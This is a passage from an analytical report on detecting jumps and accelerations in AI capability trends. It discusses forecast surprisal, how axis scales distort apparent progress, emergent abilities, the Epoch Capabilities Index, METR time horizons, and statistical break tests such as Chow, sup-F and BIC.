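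A high result can become more surprising as forecasters learn more. On Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, traders at first gave 11 percent to a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours or more and 18 percent to one below 6 hours. In a later snapshot, they gave 5 percent and 4 percent. They had become more confident that the horizon would fall between 6 and 24 hours, so the surprisal of a result of 24 hours or more rose from 3.2 bits to 4.3.

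### Preparedness and recorded forecasts

The main argument for the criterion is that surprise measures how unprepared people were. A government that expects a model capable of serious cyberattacks within a year can start securing its systems, but one that expects the same model in 2035 probably will not start yet, and may be unprepared if the model arrives sooner. This is true whether or not the model is on trend. Surprise depends on the forecaster, which is an advantage for this purpose because the relevant forecasts are those of the people who have to act. Every government can be unprepared for a jump that a company's own staff expected.

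But the criterion measures expectations, and people can expect something without preparing for it. It also depends as much on the forecasters as on AI. If they are ignorant, steady progress will look like a series of discontinuities. If they give very wide ranges, almost nothing will look discontinuous. For example, someone who thinks next year's time horizon could as easily be one hour as a thousand will never register many bits of surprise. A researcher who wants to know whether AI development itself has changed should therefore not rely on surprise alone. In the case of the time horizon, much of the gap between forecast and result came from the panel's use of an old doubling time rather than from a change in AI development.

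The criterion is useless when people reconstruct their expectations afterwards. Someone who has seen the result may sincerely remember half expecting it, or may exaggerate how surprised they were. Even an expert's immediate reaction, such as Chollet's description of o3 as a step-function increase, does not include a probability, so we cannot convert it into bits of surprise.

Recording forecasts in advance solves this problem. The record shows who made each forecast, when, and with what probabilities, and over many questions it also shows whether the forecaster is calibrated. Bets penalize careless answers and discourage people from claiming extreme views they don't hold, but these incentives are weak in markets with play money and a few dozen traders, such as the Manifold markets on time horizons.

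Records also show that forecasters don't always err in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research and found the median forecast mostly accurate. The respondents were largely junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040, so they were not typical of the public. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same survey's combined forecast was too low for scores on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and too high for growth in AI's prominence with the public. Some of the project's own forecasters had predicted too much progress on two benchmarks of programming and AI research.

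Later forecasts can still drift after a forecast is recorded, but the record makes the drift visible. One can allow for it by always using forecasts made the same length of time ahead, which a yearly survey that closes each January does almost automatically. If one model's forecast were made a year before its release and another's only a week before, the first model would look more discontinuous merely because its forecasters had less information.

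Even a careful record of forecasts covers only the questions somebody thought to ask, which may exclude the abilities that would surprise people most. Someone must also be able to measure the outcome, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities METR tracks are becoming harder to measure. One commenter on the Manifold market for a 3-hour horizon was already inclined to bet that the question would end without a valid answer.

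## How the measuring scale creates or hides jumps

The same improvement can look small or large depending on the scale of the vertical axis. METR puts the 50 percent time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 73 days later, at 719 minutes. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling covers the same distance, the step is log₂(719/293), or 1.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 105 days, that is 136 days of progress, which puts Opus 4.6 about two months ahead of the trend. On a linear axis, where every minute covers the same distance, the step is 426 minutes. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes in December 2024, and from o1 to Opus 4.5 the horizon grew by an average of 0.72 minutes a day. At that rate, the step is almost 600 days of progress, which puts Opus 4.6 about seventeen months ahead of the trend.

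The assumed doubling time of 105 days lies between two estimates from METR (2026), which estimated 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Those estimates would make the step worth 170 or 115 days. But the doubling time does not explain the gap between the two axes. If the baseline on both axes is the change from o1 to Opus 4.5, when the horizon doubled every 122 days, the step is still 158 days on one axis and 594 on the other.

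Measurement error also matters more on the linear axis. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If one holds Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes, the step is between 12 and 394 days of progress on the logarithmic axis. On the linear axis it is between 35 days and 14 years, and the upper end would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. (The figure for Opus 4.5 has itself moved. It went from 289 minutes to 320 when METR changed its tasks, and METR lists a further correction to its calculations in March 2026.)

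### What a change of scale preserves

Changing the scale means applying an increasing function *g* to every score *y*. This always preserves the order of the models. If *g* has the form *ay* + *b*, with *a* positive, it also preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Any other function, such as the logarithm that converts hours to doublings, changes those relative sizes.

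Changing the scale can also change the curvature of a trend. If *y* rises at a constant rate *r*, then the rescaled measure *g*(*y*) rises at the rate *g*′(*y*) × *r*, which varies as *y* grows unless *g* is a straight line. Two analysts with the same data can therefore disagree about whether progress is steady or accelerating without either making a mistake. Whether AI progress is exponential likewise depends on the scale used to measure it.

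Sharp breaks are sturdier. If *y* leaps in an instant, so does *g*(*y*). If the slope of *y* suddenly doubles, the slope of *g*(*y*) doubles at that moment too, because *g*′(*y*) multiplies the slopes on both sides equally. In practice, though, researchers measure slopes over months, and during those months *y* moves to a part of the scale where *g*′(*y*) is different. A smooth change of scale can thus make a gradual acceleration appear or disappear. It takes a scale with a bend of its own to produce a sharp one, for instance a scale that joins an easy benchmark to a harder one with different properties. (Some suspect that the acceleration of 2024 came partly from such a change of benchmarks.)

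A lead in months can survive any change of scale. Suppose the baseline predicts the score *b*(*t*) at time *t*, and a model released at *t*₀ scores *y*. Its lead *L* is the extra time the baseline needs to reach that score:

*b*(*t*₀ + *L*) = *y*

Applying *g* to both sides leaves *L* unchanged. On a linear axis, the 105-day doubling trend becomes a steep curve, but starting from Opus 4.5 it still reaches 719 minutes after 136 days. The figure of almost 600 days comes only from replacing that curve with a new straight line fitted to the values in minutes.

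For older models, we often don't need to fit a curve. DeepSeek-R1 beat o1-mini on the Epoch Capabilities Index four months after o1-mini's release, which we can tell from the dates and the order of the scores alone. But when a model sets a new record, no other model has reached that score yet. Estimating when one will requires extending a curve, and choosing which curve to extend again means choosing a scale.

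A short history may not settle that choice. The table uses the horizons that METR published in January 2026.

| Step | Days | Minutes gained per day | Doublings per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The last three rows alone look straighter on a linear axis, because the horizon was growing by about a minute a day while the doublings were becoming less frequent. But that line does not work as a long-run trend. Extending it backwards gives a horizon of zero at the end of 2024, which is inconsistent with the first row. METR uses an exponential for a similar reason, since it fits the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. A good fit to past data does not guarantee that later data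 will follow a straight line on the same axis.

### Floors and ceilings in percentage scores

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a model gets right, and that scale distorts steady progress in a predictable way. The next table shows the scores of an imaginary series of models, whose capability rises by one unit a year, on two benchmarks of equal difficulty. The scores are calculated with the S-curve from the first section, 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

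| | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score, broad benchmark (*α* = 1) | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Score, narrow benchmark (*α* = 4) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 50% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

On the broad benchmark, progress seems to accelerate until year 3 and then slow. On the narrow one, the score stays flat for two years, climbs to near the maximum in the next two or three, and then stays flat again. On real benchmarks, the floor is often above 0 and the ceiling below 100 percent. Guessing alone earns 25 percent on a test with four options per question, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100, as Ho and colleagues point out.

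A common remedy is to plot the log-odds of the score, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which turns the S-curve into a straight line. This can greatly change how large a jump appears. On the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, the best score with the standard software rose from 0.51 percent in March 2026 to 7.78 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7 percent in September. In percentage points, the second step is 7.6 times as large as the first, which put GPT-6 Astra roughly two years ahead of the earlier rate. In log-odds, the steps are 2.8 and 3.0 units, which put it only a couple of months ahead.

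A weakness of the log-odds scale is that it magnifies tiny differences near zero. If the first score had been 0.25 percent instead of 0.51, the first step would have been 3.5 units, larger than GPT-6 Astra's. A score of zero has no finite log-odds, so GPT-3's 0 percent on the original ARC-AGI puzzles could not serve as the start of a trend.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about how scales affect apparent jumps across model sizes before they argued about jumps across release dates. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In arithmetic, for example, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at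 about 2 × 10^22 operations. If abilities often arrive this way, a developer might train a somewhat larger model and find that it can do something dangerous that no earlier model had come close to doing.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produces many of these rises. One common metric, exact match, gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is *p*^10.

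| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match score | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A model's underlying skill and its number of wrong tokens can both improve in equal steps while its exact-match score stays near the floor and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden rises became smooth. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics: exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option gets the highest probability and none otherwise. By choosing similarly harsh metrics, they made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities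 suddenly.

Wei replied that for many tasks exact match is what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei and colleagues had also conceded in 2022 that exact match can hide gradual improvement on long answers. But they had seen sharp rises on classification tasks too, where answers are short.

Later work supports parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted scores against training loss instead of model size. On several tests, models stayed at chance level until the loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother metrics. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. At some sizes, only some runs learned a skill,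 and the proportion that did changed gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model of each size could therefore see a sudden rise that is partly luck.

A benchmark's questions, like its metric, can create or hide jumps. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies item response theory, a method psychologists developed to analyse exams, to individual questions. In its simplest form, a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))); an extra term can be added for lucky guesses. The benchmark score is the average of this probability over all the questions, so how it rises with ability depends on how the questions' difficulties are distributed. If half the questions have difficulty −6 and half have +6, a model that improves from −3 to +3 goes only from 48 to 52 percent. Progress seems to stall,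 then seems to speed up when models become able to answer the harder half.

A sharp rise in exact-match scores can be real and important, because a program with one wrong token may not run. But if a smoother metric was improving steadily beforehand, people could have predicted the rise, and it was a discontinuity only relative to a baseline that ignored that metric. The cases Du and colleagues found are more troubling because the smoother metrics they tried did not improve steadily before the rise.

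### The curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. One can see where its units come from by solving the S-curve for a model's capability. If a model scores *s* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α*, then

*C* = *D* + (1/*α*) ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)).

On a benchmark with *α* = 1, going from 50 to 90 percent adds 2.2 units of capability, and going from 90 to 99 percent adds 2.4. The nine-point gain counts for slightly more than the forty-point gain because of the decision to use a logistic curve, which the scores themselves don't require.

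Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent. On that line, the step from 90 to 99 percent is less than a quarter the size of the step from 50 to 90. The two versions fit the data about equally well, explaining 86.4 and 86.8 percent of the variation in scores, so the data do not determine which step was larger.

The problem extends beyond the choice between two curves. Suppose only that a better model scores higher on every benchmark, so that its score on benchmark *i* is some increasing function *fᵢ*(*C*). One can then replace *C* with *g*(*C*), for any increasing *g*, and replace each *fᵢ* with a function that first undoes *g*. The predicted scores stay the same, but every gap between models may change. The ECI rules this out through the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve, apart from being shifted and stretched. That is a strong assumption about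 40 benchmarks that range from common-sense questions to research mathematics.

The choice of curve has little effect on the broad picture. Most models have a middling score on at least some benchmark, where the logistic curve is nearly straight, and the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. The choice matters more for identifying a jump, because a jump is one gap compared with its neighbours, and the curve affects the relative sizes of gaps. The problem is worst for the newest models, which are close to the ceiling on old benchmarks, while few models have yet done well on the new ones. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

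### Time horizons and the share of tasks solved

METR's time horizon comes from the same family of models. Taking the log-odds of its formula for success on a task of length *t* gives

log-odds of success = *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*).

Here ln *h* represents capability and ln *t* represents difficulty. METR gives each model essentially the same tasks, so the share a model solves nearly determines its horizon.

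Suppose a set of tasks were spread evenly, in doublings, from one second to 30 hours. That is a range of about 17 doublings. A model would solve most tasks shorter than its horizon and few longer ones, so the share it solved, *S*, would be roughly log₂(*h*)/17, with *h* in seconds. Turned round, this is

*h* ≈ 2^(17*S*) seconds.

If tasks were spread evenly, each doubling of the horizon would add about 6 percentage points to the raw score. METR's tasks are not spread quite so evenly, but a doubling in its data also adds about 6 points. Opus 4.6's horizon was 426 minutes longer than Opus 4.5's, a gain of 1.3 doublings. By this rule, the same gain is around 8 points of raw score, or about 18 of METR's 228 tasks.

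An exponential rise in the horizon is therefore close to a linear rise in the share of tasks solved. The exponential still depends partly on facts about AI. METR timed people on the tasks, and the tasks that take people longer could have turned out to be no harder for AI than the short ones. As Fithian notes, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so their steady growth over time is an empirical finding. But some of the exponential may come from how human completion times grow with difficulty. If each extra step of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by the same factor, AI that improves by a constant number of steps per year will have an exponentially growing horizon.

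METR's steps are unequal on a logarithmic scale too. Fithian and Drew Nguyen re-analysed the results of 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line in ln *t*. They found that difficulty is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their fit predicted held-out results better than a standard one, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and moved some of those horizons outside METR's 95 percent intervals.

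This correction affects comparisons with models from 2023 and 2024, but hardly changes the comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, whose horizons lie well above the flat region. Surprisingly, when Fithian and Nguyen plotted their estimates of the models' abilities directly, without converting them into human time, the chart nearly matched METR's. METR's logarithmic axis may therefore be a decent scale of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. Nobody knows whether this will hold for longer tasks, where difficulty could again flatten or steepen.

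Changing the tasks can also stretch the scale. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated earlier models. The seven models with figures for both sets kept their order, but the gaps between them changed:

| Gap | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) to GPT-5 | 4.0 doublings | 5.9 doublings |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 doublings | 0.6 doublings |

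Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5. On METR's old tasks, where the time horizon of models since 2023 doubled every 165 days, Opus 4.5 was about two months ahead of a trend running through GPT-5. On the new tasks, where the time horizon doubled every 131 days, Opus 4.5 was about one month behind. The intervals around these horizons are wide enough to include either result, and METR attributes part of the change to random noise.

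Other errors do less harm because they change all the horizons by a similar factor, so the gaps between them, measured in doublings, stay almost the same. This helps explain why ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tested, even though counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Errors that affect only the latest models are more serious. In a note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) finds that most reasonable alternatives lower the recent 50 percent horizons, generally within the published intervals. That would shrink the newest gaps relative to the older ones.

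### Whether AI capability has an interval scale

In August 2026, sceptics argued more broadly that AI capability has no good vertical axis. Judging whether progress has sped up, or whether one release was a bigger step than another, requires an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. The sceptics say neither the ECI nor the time horizon is such a scale. One reason is that their intervals depend on modelling choices, such as the logistic curve for the ECI. The other is that even a statistically perfect scale of how well models answer benchmark questions would not be a scale of how capable they are, and the relation between the two could change slope at any point. A sprinter's time measures speed exactly, and faster footballers tend to be better, but nobody thinks footballing ability rises in proportion to speed.

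Item response theory partly addresses the first reason. If every question has the same slope, one unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every question, so the unit has a constant meaning. The ECI lacks this property because its slopes differ between benchmarks, so a unit of capability adds a different amount, *α*, to the log-odds on each one. Choosing benchmarks with equal slopes might restore the property, but the unit would then be a unit of success on questions, and the second reason would still apply.

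The sceptics object most strongly to reading time horizons linearly. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, a routine update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. This is a good argument against using hours to measure general capability, but a weaker one against using them to measure how much work one can delegate. Employers pay for work by the hour, and an increase from five hours to twelve may well matter more to them than an increase from one minute to five hours.

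Epoch AI defends reading the ECI linearly. It accepts that other things people care about, such as economic value, may not rise in proportion to the index, but it treats equal gains on the index as equal gains in capability and a change of slope as a real change in the pace of progress. The best evidence for this comes from how regular the index is. Ho and colleagues put no dates and no compute figures into their model, and the capability of the best models still rose roughly in a straight line over time. When they repeated the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks, the yearly gain was almost always between 0.43 and 0.64 units, close to the original 0.55. The index also agrees with METR's results. Across the models that both cover, it explains 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, according to the formula

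time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

By this formula, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points on the public index, and the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be about 6 points. So a straight line on Epoch AI's chart and an exponential on METR's are largely the same trend on two scales.

This regularity is a good reason to use the index for forecasting, but it doesn't prove that the units are equal, because a straight line becomes an equally regular curve on any other smooth scale. The agreement with METR is also less independent than it looks, since both methods model success rates with a logistic curve and could share the same distortion. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that separate the current models from one another, so the scale depends partly on the models it measures.

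The sceptics' argument most weakens direct comparisons of size, such as a claim that the step to one model was twice as large as the step to another, because a different scale can reverse them. A claim that a model is five months ahead of trend is less vulnerable because it needs only an ordering of the models and a defensible guess about when the old trend would have reached the new score. That guess can be wrong, but later models will show how many months ahead the model was, whatever the units on the vertical axis.

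## Fitting a trend after the fact: start points, breakpoints and tests

To measure how many months ahead of trend a model is, an analyst has to decide what the old trend was, usually after seeing the whole series. The analyst may then choose a start date or breakpoint that makes steady progress look like an acceleration, or fit a flexible curve to all the scores that smooths away a real jump.

The invented series below shows the first error. True progress is a constant 3 points a quarter, and measurement error shifts each score by up to 2 points.

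| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 104 | 108 | 108 | 113 | 114 | 117 | 119 | 124 | 126 | 131 | 133 | 138 |

A single line through all twelve scores rises by 3.0 points a quarter. Separate lines through quarters 1–7 and quarters 8–12 rise by 2.5 and 3.5 points a quarter, so an analyst who splits the series after quarter 7 will report that progress sped up by about 40 percent when it did not.

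The jump in the first section's table (100, 110, 120, 130, then 165, 175, 185, 195) shows the second error. One straight line through all eight scores explains 97 percent of their variation. It misses by only 10 points in years 3 and 4, because the jump has made the line steeper. A cubic curve misses by no more than 8 points, and a polynomial of degree seven passes through every score. Anyone looking for a jump should therefore fit the baseline only to the scores before it.

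### Testing for a break

The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, checks for a break at a date that the analyst fixed beforehand, perhaps because a company had announced a new training method. The analyst fits one line to the whole series and adds up the squared errors, which gives the residual sum of squares, RSS₁. Fitting separate lines before and after the date gives a second sum, RSS₂. The second sum is never larger, since two lines can always do at least as well as one. The test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

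*F* = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2] / [RSS₂ / (*n* − 4)]

Here *n* is the number of scores, 2 is the number of extra quantities the second line needs (a level and a slope), and 4 is the total for both lines. In the invented series, RSS₁ is 18.9 and RSS₂ is 7.5, so *F* is 6.1. If progress is steady and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a series of twelve scores gives an *F* above 4.46 one time in twenty. The false acceleration exceeds that threshold, so it is statistically significant by this standard.

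But the standard applies only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores. An analyst who searches for the date should use the supremum-F test, or sup-F, which computes *F* at every possible date that leaves a minimum number of scores on each side, then takes the largest value. With a minimum of three scores, the invented series has seven possible dates, and four of them give an *F* above 4.46. A steady series has a 2.5 percent chance of reaching 6.1 at any one date, but its chance of reaching 6.1 on at least one of the seven could be as high as 17 percent.

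The critical value therefore must be higher. A threshold of 9.8 would keep false alarms below 5 percent here, but it is stricter than necessary because neighbouring dates share most of their data. To find the right one, the analyst can generate thousands of series with no break, run the same search on each, and take the value that the largest *F* exceeds in only 5 percent of them.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with real AI results. The benchmark measures how well a model designs machine-learning experiments, which a separate coding model carries out. One measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. The search found the largest *F*, 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand of the series without a break gave a value that high. The multiplier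 doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3 months afterwards.

Their other measure compares the final scores that models and experts reached, however much computing time they used. For the same models and tasks, its largest *F* was 7.2, also in December 2025. With 17 models and a date fixed in advance, the probability of a value that high would be about 0.8 percent. After allowing for searching over dates, Jaffe and Sherburn put the probability at 12 percent and kept a single trend.

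Uncertainty about the break date also makes the estimated rates less certain. December 2025 was the best break in only 48 percent of resamples of the data. The 95 percent interval for the new doubling time was 1.7 to 5.0 months when the date could vary, and 2.3 to 4.8 months when it was fixed.

A series can also break more than once. The Bai–Perron method finds the best single break date, the best pair, the best three, and so on, each time minimising the total squared error. The analyst then tests whether one break is significantly better than none and whether two are better than one, and stops when another break no longer improves the fit enough. Each step involves a new search, so it needs its own critical value. A search for only one break can miss changes that a search for two would find. If progress slows down and later speeds up, a line that spans both changes averages them, and they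 can partly cancel, as *Detecting Structural Changes in High-Dimensional Multivariate Regression Models* (2026) explains.

Another way to choose is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and charges for complexity:

BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

The analyst computes the BIC for each candidate and picks the one with the lowest value. Here *k* is the number of fitted quantities. For the invented series, a single line has *k* = 2 and a BIC of 10.4. Two separate lines have *k* = 5 (two levels, two slopes and the date of the break) and a BIC of 6.8. The analyst would therefore pick the broken trend, although the series has no break. This happens because the BIC penalizes the date as one ordinary quantity, but a free choice among seven dates improves the fit by more than that penalty. If the date counts as three quantities, the BIC of the broken trend rises to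 11.8, so the single line has the lower BIC.

### The acceleration of 2024

The best-studied break in AI progress is an apparent acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI first measured it using the 17 models that set records on its capabilities index between December 2021 and November 2025. It fitted two lines that had to meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and kept the date that gave the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio (the later rate divided by the earlier one) of 1.85. Anthropic uses a slope ratio for its own models too. Epoch AI also found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons, but dated it to October 2024.

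The bent line had a lower, and therefore better, BIC than the straight line (47.0 against 50.4). Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80 percent of the samples. The 90 percent intervals were wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. The preference for a bend also depends on how heavily one penalizes the search for its date. If the date counts as three parameters, the bent line's BIC rises to 52.6, which is worse than the straight line's.

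The start date matters at least as much. Straight lines through Epoch AI's records, all ending with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, have these slopes:

| First record included | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 12.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 16.0 |

Someone can make recent progress look fast by starting the trend in February 2024, or slow by starting it in 2021.

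Progress before April 2024 was also uneven. The record rose from 104.0 to 125.8 in the 15 months between Gopher and GPT-4, then gained less than a point in the year before Claude 3 Opus, so a rate of 8.3 points a year describes neither phase. Epoch AI considered only one break, but three connected lines fit its data better. They rise by 14.6 points a year until GPT-4, stay flat until Claude 3 Opus, and then rise by 16.0 points a year. With both break dates counted in *k*, the BIC is about 45, lower than the 47.0 for one break.

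On this reading, progress in 2024 mostly returned to its earlier pace after a year's lull. But the evidence for that earlier pace is thin. Four of the first five records came within 14 weeks of one another, and the 90 percent interval for Gopher's score runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI urges caution with scores from before 2023. A single straight line also has a better BIC than the version with a lull if each breakpoint date counts as three parameters. Seventeen records are too few to settle which reading is right.

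### Comparing curves by what they predict

A more demanding test is how well a curve predicts scores it was not fitted to. In the invented series, the line through quarters 8–12 follows those five scores closely, but extended to quarter 20 it gives a score of 165. The single line gives 160, which is where the true trend will be. The extra flexibility improved the fit by following measurement error, which does not carry over to later quarters.

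Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves this way on four measures. For the capabilities index, the researchers fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024, predicted the later ones, and recorded the errors. They then added the next score and repeated the process until they reached the end of the series. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. The eight curves were:

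- one straight line
- two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
- a line with at most one bend, which the BIC had to support
- a line whose slope grows very slowly, with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

The four measures were the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. The pair of lines did best across the first three. Reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The exact shape is less certain, because several of the steeper curves also predicted well on individual measures.

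A burst of releases can make progress look faster than it was, so Epoch AI repeated the comparison on four versions of the data. One version used only record-setting models, one used the main numbered releases of three companies, and two used the best score available on each day. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Mathematics and programming, by contrast, suit such training well because a computer can often check the answers. The acceleration may therefore not extend to work that is hard to check. But the WeirdML series covers only about a year before reasoning models, which is too short to show a change of pace reliably.

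This design removes much of the advantage of hindsight, but not all of it. The test on the capabilities index begins in June 2024, before any reasoning model had come out, so nobody could have proposed a separate trend line for reasoning models then. Epoch AI chose that candidate knowing what had happened. It also grants that the "reasoning" label is imprecise, because companies began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning over the same few months.

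Curves judged only on past data can give very different forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves for base models and reasoning models to METR's time horizons, and measures the fit on the same data. Under this fit, the progress of base models began to slow in late 2024, reasoning models are about to slow too, and capabilities soon level off, whereas METR's exponential keeps rising. The two curves describe much the same past, so fit to past data alone was a poor basis for choosing between them. No plateau had appeared by May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the series. Fithian and Nguyen, who re-analysed the data up to that point, accept that the growth was exponential.

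In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes looking instead for a "jolt", an increase in acceleration itself. The criterion is that the third derivative of capability *C* with respect to time, divided by *C*, stays above zero. This isn't a usable test for AI, because steady exponential growth satisfies it. If *C* = *e*^(*kt*), the quantity is *k*³, which is positive whenever there is growth. On a logarithmic scale the same series is a straight line, and its third derivative is zero. A third derivative is also very hard to estimate from a few noisy scores. Orban tested the detector only on simulated series, where it raised false alarms 5 to 15 percent of the time.

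### How the design moves the break

Epoch AI's later update, with data up to September 2026, still splits models by type. It gives the two rates used earlier to measure o1-mini's jump, 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. These rates measure something different from the original 8 and 15. The first analysis compared the whole field before and after a date, while the update compares two groups of models that overlapped in time for several months.

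The designs also allow different kinds of change. Lines that must meet can show an acceleration but not a jump, so the fit represents any jump as extra slope. In the update, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other line in September 2024 and rises about 8 points a year faster. If both lines are extended backwards, they cross in February 2024. An analyst who forces the lines to meet would tend to find a break months before the first reasoning model, even if nothing changed until that model came out, so a breakpoint in April 2024 is weak evidence that anything changed in April.

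Still, progress does seem to have sped up before September. The line for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4, at the beginning of the lull. These models gained 0.3 points in the first year and 11.1 in the second, so the average of 6 points a year matches neither year. If the line starts with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 instead, it rises by 10.8 points a year. The table compares the alternatives.

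| Design | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Jump in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two connected lines | 8.3 until April 2024 | 15.5 | Not allowed |
| Three connected lines | 14.6 until March 2023, then 0 until February 2024 | 16.0 | Not allowed |
| Split by type of model, from GPT-4 | 6 | 14 | 4.7 points |
| Split by type of model, from Claude 3 Opus | 11 | 14 | 4.9 points |

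Moving the start by one model reduces the slope ratio from more than 2 to about 1.3, while the jump stays at nearly 5 points. The claim that reasoning models brought a jump is therefore more robust than the claim that they doubled the pace of progress. The faster progress of non-reasoning models during 2024 needs another explanation. Companies may have been using reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics before they sold models that reasoned at length, or their training data may have improved. There isn't enough public information to distinguish between these possibilities.

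### How soon an acceleration becomes visible

A test that detects an acceleration only years later is of little use to someone who has to respond now. Ho and colleagues estimated how long detection would take by simulating AI progress with a known acceleration. In a typical simulation, capability rose steadily from 2020 until the start of 2027, when its rate of growth doubled. They generated hundreds of models and about 30 benchmarks, gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone. They then fitted a line with one bend to the best models and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it passed a threshold.

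The two to three months given in the first section is the time needed to detect a doubling of pace when noise is moderate and all models speed up. Detection was only slightly faster when the pace quadrupled. Noise had a much larger effect. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27 percent faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

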